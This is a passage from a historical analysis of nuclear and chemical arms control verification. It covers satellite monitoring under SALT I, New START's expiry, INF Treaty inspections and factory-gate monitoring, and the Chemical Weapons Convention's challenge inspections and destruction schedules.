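Scientists returned to the monitoring problem in 1976, when the Geneva disarmament conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Although no ban on underground tests was close, the group designed a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake records and ran three large trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In each trial, stations in many countries sent in data, and the scientists learned which parts of the system worked.

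Governments risked little by joining these trials, because a seismometer records ground movements and reveals almost nothing about a country's other forces. Participants also did not have to stop testing or admit inspectors. Negotiators later built some of the group's methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, so they did not have to start by arguing over whether the instruments would work. Daley treats the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but notes that the work took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions.

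The technical work did not settle how much access inspectors should have. The 1996 treaty allows on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, and several states that must ratify it first still have not done so. Its monitoring stations are already operating.

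## Satellites and the SALT I agreements of 1972

Seismic stations can record a nuclear test from another continent, but they cannot count missiles. In August 1960 the United States found a way to count them without Soviet permission. A satellite from a secret programme called Corona photographed the Soviet Union and dropped a capsule of film, which an aircraft caught in mid-air near Hawaii. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Corona's pictures were the main reason for the low American estimate of Soviet missile launchers in September 1961.

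The Soviet Union at first objected to satellite reconnaissance. In 1962 it proposed a United Nations declaration against gathering intelligence from orbit, but it launched its own first photographic satellite the same year and dropped the demand in 1963. Each government could now observe the other without permission, so neither had to open its territory to inspection first. The Soviet Union lost more from this because it had kept more hidden. But once the United States had photographed a missile base, the Soviet Union no longer had reason to refuse a treaty to keep that base secret.

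### What satellites could count

A missile silo is a deep, concrete-lined hole that takes many months to build, so a satellite passing over every few weeks was unlikely to miss one. Analysts could also count heavy bombers parked at their bases, and submarines once they left the building hall for fitting out. Radars and listening posts near the test ranges provided information about missiles in flight, such as how many warheads each one released.

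Satellite photographs left much else hidden. A storage bunker looks the same from above whether it holds ten warheads or a hundred. Photographs could not show how many warheads a missile in a closed silo carried, or how many spare missiles were in a factory. Missiles on trucks could move at night or under cloud, which later led negotiators to return to on-site inspection.

### The freeze that failed in 1964

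In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. The United States wanted extensive on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused.

A freeze fit poorly with the Soviet view of inspection because neither side would be disarming. That March the Soviet ambassador in Washington said that his country's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official collection of American records. He was talking about visits to closed nuclear plants, but the same policy would have ruled out inspecting a missile freeze. Moscow did not always follow it. As Coe and Vaynman note, Moscow proposed at one stage to inspect declared missiles and the factories that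 made them, presumably to catch American cheating.

American officials had doubts about their own proposal. When senior officials approved a paper on verifying the freeze in June 1964, they had not decided what controls to put on launchers, which missile defences to include, or whether spot inspections would also need surveillance aircraft. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* shows that they also wanted a secret annex on the role of intelligence and the risk of exposing its sources. Other officials worried that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn too much about American designs. One senior official later said that inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

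### Why a freeze succeeded in 1972

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The five-year Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new silos for long-range missiles after July 1 and capped their missile submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one.

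| | Freeze proposed in 1964 | SALT I |
|---|---|---|
| **Main limits** | Missiles, bombers and missile defences | Silos, submarine launch tubes and missile defences |
| **Monitoring** | On-site inspection | Each side's own satellites and other sensors |
| **Long-range land-based missiles** | About 800 American and 200 Soviet | 1,054 American launchers and about 1,600 Soviet, including those under construction |
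| **Outcome** | No agreement | Both agreements in force from October 1972 |

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let the United States stop asking for inspectors. They also point out that SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could see reliably, rather than missiles, as the 1964 proposal would have. A memorandum from the early Nixon years in the CIA's files supports their account. It listed questions for a new Verification Panel, including whether American intelligence alone could monitor each possible limit well enough.

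However, they wrongly place the first American spy satellites after the freeze proposal. Corona had already been returning film for more than three years by then. Its cameras did improve, from showing objects about 40 feet across at first to objects about six feet across by the end. But the United States could probably have counted silos from orbit in 1964. It asked for inspectors largely because it wanted to freeze the missiles themselves and improvements to them.

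The main rival explanation for the 1972 agreements is that the Soviet Union had caught up. A freeze in 1964 would have held it to about a quarter as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States, so it had good reason to refuse even if the freeze had not required inspectors. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, although the Americans still led in bombers and warheads. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this objection in a footnote.

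Monitoring and the military balance both changed between 1964 and 1972, so comparing the two cases cannot separate these explanations. Better satellites may explain why Washington could accept a freeze without inspectors, while parity may explain why Moscow could accept any freeze.

Politics mattered too. The State Department records that US-Soviet relations worsened in 1965 as the Vietnam War escalated, and that Johnson pressed for a strategic arms agreement only in his last two years in office. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer traces the ABM Treaty largely to Congress. Nixon's Defense Department wanted twelve missile defence sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding even the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Defence officials then began to favour strict limits because they wanted to restrict the Soviet Union to the level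 of defences Congress would fund at home.

When Congress seemed more willing to pay, the same officials asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. In 1969 Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had hoped for an agreement that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", but he and Nixon eventually concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. Maurer's account therefore also supports the parity explanation, at least for missile defences.

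### Rules for watching each other

Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, and Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), set out monitoring rules in almost the same words. Each party would use its national technical means to check the other's compliance. Neither would interfere with the other's means, for example by blinding a satellite, or deliberately conceal things from them. Garwin and Sagdeev point out that the ABM Treaty set the precedent of explicitly accepting and protecting this monitoring. Ten years earlier, Moscow had wanted the United Nations to condemn such monitoring.

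The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Soviet shipyards could therefore keep building submarines indoors, but a new roof over a row of silos would have been suspicious. The United States put shelters over silos while converting them for newer missiles, and the Soviet Union complained.

These rules required less of the lagging power than inspection would have, but they still left its silos visible to an enemy choosing targets, because it was not allowed to hide them from treaty monitors. This mattered little in 1972, because both sides had already photographed each other's silos.

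Neither side had to complete a stage before the other began. Both agreed to start no new silos after the same date, and if one had resumed, the other would probably have seen the digging long before the new missiles were ready. The agreement did set an order for replacing old weapons. To add submarine launchers above a certain number, the Soviet Union had to begin scrapping an equal number of older launchers by the time the submarine carrying the new ones started sea trials. It fell behind in 1976, admitted the delay, and agreed to hold back trials of further submarines until it had caught up.

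The two governments settled that problem in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it dealt with compliance questions, ambiguous situations and procedures for dismantling weapons. The commission could not rule against either government, but it let them raise suspicions without making public accusations. It also eased the difficulty, which Nixon's officials had foreseen, of revealing a violation without revealing how they had detected it.

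The commission could not always resolve what satellite photographs left unclear. In 1973 American satellites found new Soviet silos of an unusual design. Moscow said they were underground launch control centres. Washington eventually accepted this, but critics were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among the alleged violations. An inspector allowed inside could probably have settled the question quickly.

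The activities a treaty permits also affect how easily outsiders can monitor it. According to Maurer, American officials who wanted a complete ban on missile defences argued that any test would then reveal a violation. The Defense Department wanted to keep the right to test, even though this made Soviet cheating harder to detect. Negotiators therefore had to write technical definitions, including limits on radar power, to separate permitted tests from forbidden ones.

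### More warheads on the same launchers

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, just as both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried about ten. A submarine with 16 Poseidons could therefore threaten some 160 targets, while satellite photographs would show only 16 launch tubes. By common estimates, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

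The limits of satellites only partly explain why the agreement did not ban multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States proposed banning them, including flight tests, but insisted on on-site inspection. Radars and listening posts could have monitored a ban on flight tests fairly well without inspectors. The Soviet Union proposed banning production while still allowing tests. Each government's proposal suited its position in the arms race. The Americans had already tested such missiles, so a ban on tests would have preserved their lead. The Soviet version would have let Moscow finish developing the technology under a production ban that nobody could check from outside.

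Paul Nitze helped negotiate SALT I and later became one of its critics. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the agreement had appeared to slow the arms race without stopping the Soviet build-up. His complaint left out the growth in American warheads. But the agreement did stop both countries from adding silos, even as they added warheads.

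### When better sensors become better spies

Satellites may have made SALT I possible, but Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better sensors do not always make later agreements easier. Information that a state can collect without permission widens the range of possible agreements, because the treaty exposes nothing new. But when a sensor needs the host's consent, as a camera at an inspection site does, a more powerful one that reveals more about compliance may also reveal more about everything else. Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that both sides quietly accepted this.

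In Vaynman's account, the suitability of such equipment depends on whether the inspecting state can limit what it collects and prove to the host that it has done so. Researchers have designed devices that confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design. But the host has to trust the device, which may require the inspecting state to explain exactly how it works.

Even satellites can reveal enough to endanger the country being watched. Suppose a treaty allows a country 50 missiles on trucks. A satellite that photographs its bases once a week may be enough to check the total without showing where each truck will be the next day. A fleet that photographs them every ten minutes can check the total more accurately, but it can also follow each truck, so a rival might be able to destroy all 50 at once. The country would then have good reason to hide its trucks, even if it had only the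 50 it was allowed. A promise not to conceal them would put it at far greater risk than the same promise about silos did in 1972.

### What remains after New START

New START used both satellites and inspectors. It limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. To check warheads, inspectors chose a missile. The host opened its nose and covered the contents so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

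Other rules helped the satellites' operators know where to look. Under New START, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia and the United States exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, Ifft writes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026).

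This system broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and stopped exchanging data in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for one more year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump declined and called for a new agreement, with China in the talks. New START expired on February 5, 2026.

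China has usually taken the lagging power's position, refusing arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. President Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026. The three agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

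Ifft judges that satellites and other national technical means still monitor silos, submarines and heavy bombers effectively, but that both sides are losing track of deployed warheads. A country with 100 silo-based missiles, each carrying one warhead but with room for three, can go from 100 warheads to 300 without adding a silo. Satellite images might show the maintenance trucks, but they would not show how many warheads the crews installed. The United States could reinstall warheads it removed to meet the treaty's limits, and Russia could also load more onto its missiles.

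The ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring expired with New START, as did the treaty's consultative commission, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as its compliance body. By early December 2026 Russia had told the United Nations that it would stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 2026). American radars can still track those satellites. But if either country now jams or blinds the other's satellites, they have no treaty commission in which to raise it.

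## The INF Treaty of 1987

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union replaced its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in December 1983, and to seek talks in the meantime. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, abolished all of these missiles and banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

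The Soviet Union led in intermediate-range missiles. No American ones had reached Europe by November 1981, when Reagan first offered to cancel their deployment if Moscow scrapped its own. Yet Washington still asked for inspectors and Moscow still refused them, as they had when Moscow was behind. The Soviet attitude to inspection seems to have depended less on who led in a particular weapon than on how much the Soviet Union kept secret.

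### Why satellites were not enough

A crew can drive a truck-mounted launcher to another base at night or park it under a roof. If a satellite photographs a launcher at one base on Monday and a launcher at another on Thursday, analysts cannot tell whether they have seen one launcher or two. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the American arms control agency, contrasted mobile launchers with silos on this point in a 1987 speech that Coe and Vaynman cite.

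The Soviet Union also planned to keep making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile, at the Votkinsk plant that had assembled the SS-20. The two missiles looked much alike, and each travelled in a closed canister, so even a photograph of every canister leaving the plant would not have shown which missile was inside.

### The demand for inspection anywhere, at any time

According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States demanded inspection "anytime anywhere" in the first round of talks, which ended when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, dates the proposal to March 1987, when the United States presented a full draft treaty. The newspaper article that Coe and Vaynman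 cite for the demand also appeared that month, so the formal proposal may date from then, even if American negotiators had raised the idea earlier.

The Soviet Union, which had previously refused intrusive on-site verification, accepted it in principle at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive inspection than the United States was prepared to accept. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while his government would let them inside.

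American agencies now had to consider that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspection. Critics called the anywhere-anytime inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The United States dropped the plan in favour of visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at one factory gate in each country. Less than a month before the signing, American negotiators were still trying to exclude some American sites from inspection.

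The original demand carried little risk for Washington while Moscow was sure to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and thereby give it the moral high ground. Goldschmidt had suspected Soviet leaders of a similar tactic in 1947. A government's demand for inspection is therefore weak evidence of how much inspection it would accept.

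### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Gorbachev's politics explain much of his interest in a treaty. He came to power in March 1985 and thought the arms race was devastating the Soviet economy. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making an INF agreement conditional on agreements about strategic weapons and missile defence. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memorandum, Yakovlev's case rested mainly on American politics. He argued that a scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the change the next day. This is good evidence of why Gorbachev wanted a treaty quickly, but he had already accepted inspection in principle four months earlier.

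Some Soviet leaders had also concluded that military secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections of conventional forces would let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

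Coe and Vaynman interpret these as weaknesses that threatened officials' careers more than the country's safety. Shevardnadze's memoir fits that reading, although he wrote it after the event and had argued for inspections himself. Akhromeyev's objection is more ambiguous, since it would have been valuable for NATO to learn that the divisions facing it were disorganised.

The Soviet Union had accepted its first inspections of military activity on its own territory in the Stockholm Document, which it signed with the United States and 33 European nations in September 1986. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the American inspection agency's official history, describes how teams of four officers could inspect large military exercises and the host could not refuse. States in opposing alliances could each make only one such challenge inspection a year, and there were five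 in all in 1987. Moscow was also softening its position on inspection in the chemical weapons talks in those years.

The Stockholm document set a precedent, but it took effect only in January 1987, after Reykjavik, so the Soviet Union can't have learned from experience that inspectors were harmless before it accepted them for missiles. Watching soldiers on manoeuvres also reveals much less than visiting a missile base. The August debate probably mattered more than the document that followed, because it forced the leadership to decide whether the military's objections were sound.

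The leadership had also come to see less danger in openness. In their history of Soviet arms control decisions, which Coe and Vaynman cite, Alexander Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov write that several agencies re-examined the old fears of inspection and found them exaggerated. Papers that the defence adviser Vitaly Kataev kept from the preparations for Reykjavik show an interest in inspecting missile factories. This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the later Soviet offers as bluffs, although some may have been.

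Gorbachev's circle also doubted that the West would attack. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote a January 1986 diary entry in which Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Khrushchev, by his son's account, had feared that the West might strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Gorbachev had a much larger nuclear arsenal than Khrushchev did in 1955, so he could show inspectors his SS-20 bases without giving the United States a realistic chance of disarming him.

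These explanations are compatible, and none explains the whole decision. Gorbachev's politics explain the timing of the treaty, while the reassessment of secrecy and danger better explains why he accepted inspectors. The records of 1986 are more direct evidence of that reassessment than the memoirs are. But the General Staff's archives remain closed, so historians cannot check what the military expected inspectors to find.

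### The schedule

When they signed the treaty, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, including diagrams and coordinates of their missile bases. They made this disclosure, which neither could take back, almost six months before the US Senate approved the treaty. The table follows the text in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty*.

| Deadline | Disarmament | Inspection |
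|---|---|---|
| December 8, 1987: signing | None required | Exchange of data |
| June 1, 1988: entry into force | Production and flight tests stop; reductions begin | None yet |
| July 1, 1988 | Reductions continue | Updated data due; baseline inspections and gate monitoring may begin |
| End of August 1988 | Deployed shorter-range missiles, and all their launchers, reach elimination sites | Baseline inspections end; short-notice visits may begin |
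| December 1, 1989 | No shorter-range missiles left | Inspectors watch the destruction |
| November 1, 1990 | Each side's intermediate-range missiles carry no more than 200 warheads | Inspectors watch the destruction |
| June 1, 1991 | No intermediate-range missiles left | Close-out inspections of remaining sites |
| End of May 2001 | The ban continues | Short-notice visits and gate monitoring end |

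During the sixty days of baseline inspections, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Richter writes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the results generally confirmed the lists.

The inspectors then watched the destruction. Crews blew up, burned, crushed or cut apart the missiles, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads. The treaty let each side first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, so a government that changed its mind would have had to rebuild the missiles but not the warheads.

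The other side had sixty days after each base's scheduled closing date to carry out a close-out inspection. If it sent nobody, the base still counted as eliminated, so neither government could hold up the process by refusing to certify a site.

For a short-notice visit, a team gave at least 16 hours' warning of its arrival in the country but did not name the site until after it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. On these visits, inspectors could go only to current or former missile sites on the lists, so American inspectors would have had no right to search an unlisted warehouse even if the Soviet Union had hidden an SS-20 there.

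### Unequal cuts

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, of which 889 were intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range. The United States destroyed 846, of which 677 were intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range. The next table, calculated from Richter's yearly figures, shows how many missiles each side still had.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 846 | 1,846 |
| After one year | 513 | 824 |
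| After two years | 351 | 200 |
| After three years | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles faster because it had more to destroy, especially shorter-range missiles, which had an early deadline. After two years it had 200 missiles left, and the United States had 351. The Soviet missiles were all SS-20s, which together could carry 600 warheads, while the American missiles carried one each.

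The limit for November 1990 removed this difference. Each side could keep missiles with up to 200 warheads in total, which allowed the Soviet Union 66 SS-20s and the United States 200 missiles. If either government had abandoned the treaty at that point, neither would have had a large lead. Richter calls this reciprocity of results, as opposed to equal cuts at every step. The equal percentage cuts in the American outline of 1962 would have preserved the leading power's advantage until the end.

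Moscow had a strong reason to accept the larger cuts. Pershing IIs in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes, while the SS-20 could not reach the American mainland from its bases. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". His military supported the treaty but resented losing 239 new SS-23s, which by Soviet accounts had a range of only 400 kilometres and so fell below the treaty's limit.

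### Watching one factory gate

The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one factory for as long as thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. Inspectors on both sides could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. The host had to send every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile through a single gate.

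Checking a vehicle at Votkinsk took up to four steps:

1. The Soviet side declared any shipment large enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated that it contained nothing banned.
2. The Americans measured the vehicle or its cargo. If they found no object inside that was big enough to be a banned missile, it could leave.
3. If the shipment was an SS-25 in its canister, they could use an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to check the size of the missile's second stage.
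4. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside.

The scan worked because the treaty allowed a new missile to share only one similar-looking stage with a banned one. Coe and Vaynman write that the SS-20 and SS-25 had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions. Richter writes that the second stages were also quite similar, differing in length by only a few centimetres. On either account, the inspectors needed only to measure the second stage accurately.

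Opening eight canisters a year would have been a weak check without the scanner. Suppose the plant shipped 60 missiles in a year and three were SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a scanner could check all 60.

The Soviet Union kept the SS-25's design secret but not its production rate, because the inspectors' monthly reports listed how many vehicles had left carrying missiles of that size. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, gate monitoring provided the minimum openness the United States needed, and the Soviet Union could accept that much. The United States gave up less, since Magna had already stopped making the banned motors.

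The equipment was not ready when the inspectors arrived in July 1988, so at first they relied on visual checks. In early 1989 the Soviet side raised concerns about the safety of the X-rays, the joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. In March it refused to let the Americans scan three railcars carrying missile stages. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries settled the dispute in five days of meetings at the plant. By Richter's account, there were no further problems. Soviet officials had good reason to care about details such as the size of the image, because a slightly larger image might reveal more of a permitted missile.

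### How far inspection and disarmament ran in parallel

Inspection began slightly before destruction, and the two then continued at the same time. The Soviet Union blew up its first SS-12 on August 1, 1988, while baseline inspections were still under way. The United States destroyed its first missile on September 8, ten days after those inspections ended. The order was reversed at Votkinsk, where the scanner began working only after both countries had destroyed hundreds of missiles.

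The treaty set calendar deadlines for destruction and did not require anyone to certify the baseline inspections first, so the United States could not postpone its cuts by saying that it was still unsure of the Soviet lists. Baruch's plan and the joint principles of 1961 had both required a decision before the next stage could begin. Under the INF Treaty, a government that suspected cheating could raise the matter in a joint commission or, in an extreme case, give six months' notice and withdraw. By then it might have destroyed many of its missiles, but the other side would have destroyed many too, under observation.

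Both governments could take this risk partly because they were giving up only one class of weapon. Wiesner's curve implied that inspection should be most intrusive as arsenals approach zero, but inspectors under this treaty visited only listed sites until the last missile was gone. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations. A few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the thousands of other nuclear weapons each country kept. A treaty abolishing all nuclear weapons could not have relied on such limited access.

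The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The United States suspended its obligations on February 2, 2019, and withdrew on August 2, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *INF Treaty*. Russia, which had accused the United States of violations, also suspended its participation.

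The order of steps probably did not cause this collapse. Both sides had destroyed all their declared missiles by May 1991, and Washington accused Moscow of developing a new weapon, not of keeping an old one. Inspectors spent ten more years checking that the old sites stayed closed, and no major problems arose. The collapse is better evidence against letting inspections expire while a ban continues, though extending them might not have been enough. Inspectors had access only to sites listed in the 1980s and the gate of a ballistic missile plant, so they could have missed a cruise missile built and stored elsewhere. The two governments would also have needed new rules for telling the disputed missiles from permitted ones, and they never agreed on any.

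## The Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only listed sites. A ban on chemical weapons required access to unlisted sites too, because a state can make nerve gas in a plant that looks like any other chemical plant. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas in war, but not making or storing it. Iraq, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s.

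The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on April 29, 1997. It bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that only the United States and the Soviet Union admitted having chemical weapons, although another 10 to 20 countries allegedly had them. Both superpowers were therefore leading powers in this negotiation, and countries with small stocks or none were behind. Governments disagreed about how intrusive inspections could be and which countries would still have weapons during the destruction.

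### How Washington retreated from unrestricted access

Through the 1970s, Western governments wanted compulsory on-site inspection, while the Soviet bloc wanted to rely mainly on national means of verification. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of stockpile destruction. The United States asked for much more in April 1984, presenting a draft treaty that let a party request an inspection at 48 hours' notice and barred the host from refusing. According to a U.S. Army article, people came to associate this proposal with the "ominous phrase" "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal".

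The American draft was narrower than the phrase suggested. Host countries could not refuse inspections of government premises, but they could refuse inspections of private ones, because the US Constitution protects private owners against unreasonable searches. In the Soviet Union the state owned nearly all industry, so inspectors could have entered almost any Soviet factory but few American ones. In 1986 the United States added private firms that supplied a government, but the Soviet Union wanted to include all private companies. The draft also required a panel of five countries, always including the two superpowers, to approve each of these inspections. Most other delegations objected that the panel would decide on political grounds.

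On August 6, 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal and invited the other delegations to visit the military site at Shikhany, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. That December, the federation reported that the Soviet Union had, "contrary to expectations", accepted all the major verification provisions of the 1984 draft.

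As with missiles, Soviet acceptance forced American officials to consider what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. Britain had already suggested in 1986 that a host could offer alternatives to full access, such as photographs or samples taken outside the fence. Delegations then argued over what should happen if the host and the inspectors could not agree on an alternative within 24 hours. A cheating host could offer a useless alternative if it had the final decision, but if the inspectors had it, a government could not protect an aircraft factory that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

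In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed letting the host limit inspectors' access. Under the final rules of managed access, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may protect national security, and it negotiates the details with the inspectors. If it withholds something, it must try to settle the inspectors' doubts another way, and the inspectors report how much access they received.

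The host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. A company could then keep the formula of a new pesticide secret while showing that it was not making sarin. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such rules let a state safely accept more inspection.

### A challenge inspection hour by hour

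Suppose country A suspects that country B is filling shells with nerve gas in an undeclared warehouse. The table shows the earliest possible start and the deadline for each later step, based on the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Hours from the team's landing | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | A's request, naming the warehouse and the suspected violation, goes to the OPCW's head, its Executive Council and B |
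| Landing | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out; the team tells B what it has come to inspect |
| 12 hours after | B must have started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | B must have accepted A's boundary for the site or proposed a wider one |
| 36 hours | B must have brought the team to the boundary, where inspectors watch the exits and may take air and soil samples |
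| 108 hours | B must have let the team inside; if the two still disagree about the boundary, B's version applies |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends, 84 hours after the team entered, unless B agrees to extend it |

The Executive Council has 41 members. To stop the inspection, three-quarters of them, or 31, must vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so 11 abstentions or absences are enough to let it proceed. Neither A nor B may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, whereas the American draft of 1984 would have required the panel's approval.

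The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final report within about a month. The Council then considers whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right. If A did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

After learning the location, B has 24 hours before it must start recording departing vehicles, and 48 hours before the inspectors must be there to watch. B could drive away a few truckloads of shells in that time, although A might be watching by satellite. Cleaning up a production line is harder, because traces of nerve agent can remain in soil and drains. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding a place where someone made or spilled chemical weapons than a small stock of sealed ones.

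### The fear of disarming early

By 1989 negotiators had agreed to destroy all stocks over ten years, but not on the order of destruction. One proposal was for each state to destroy at least a ninth of its stock in each of nine annual rounds. Suppose one country has 30,000 tons of chemical agent and another has 1,500. Suppose also that a stock of less than 1,000 tons has little military value. After four rounds, the smaller country would have 833 tons left and the larger one 16,667. The larger country would keep a useful stock until the ninth round, so the smaller one would spend about five years facing a chemical arsenal it could not match.

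In 1987, France proposed letting each party keep or build a "security stock" of about 1,000 to 2,000 tons, to be destroyed in the last two years of the destruction period. A state could produce this stock at only one factory, which inspectors would monitor, but could store the weapons at five secret locations. France argued that these stocks would encourage small states to join and protect them if the large powers stopped disarming halfway.

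Even countries that had never had chemical weapons could have built security stocks. If twenty of them had each made 1,000 tons, a disarmament treaty would have added 20,000 tons to the world's supply. Most delegations opposed the plan, and President François Mitterrand withdrew it in September 1988. He also said that France had no chemical weapons, which some experts doubted.

West Germany and Italy wanted the largest holders to cut their stocks to an agreed level in the first five years, before any other country had to start. The superpowers preferred to reach that level in the eighth year. Either approach would have protected smaller holders without creating new weapons, but the early cuts would have required plants that could destroy thousands of tons a year, and the Soviet Union had none in 1989.

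President George H. W. Bush offered his own plan on September 25, 1989. If the Soviet Union joined the treaty, the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its stock within eight years of the treaty taking effect. It would destroy the last 2 per cent, which Bernauer estimated at 500 to 800 tons, by the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The United States had argued that other states would have less reason to join a treaty if the superpowers had already destroyed all their chemical weapons, and this condition seems to have rested on the same reasoning.

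Under the plan, any capable state that stayed out could delay complete disarmament indefinitely. Nobody had defined "capable", and many countries had a chemical industry that could have made chemical weapons. The Soviet Union welcomed the large cuts but rejected the condition.

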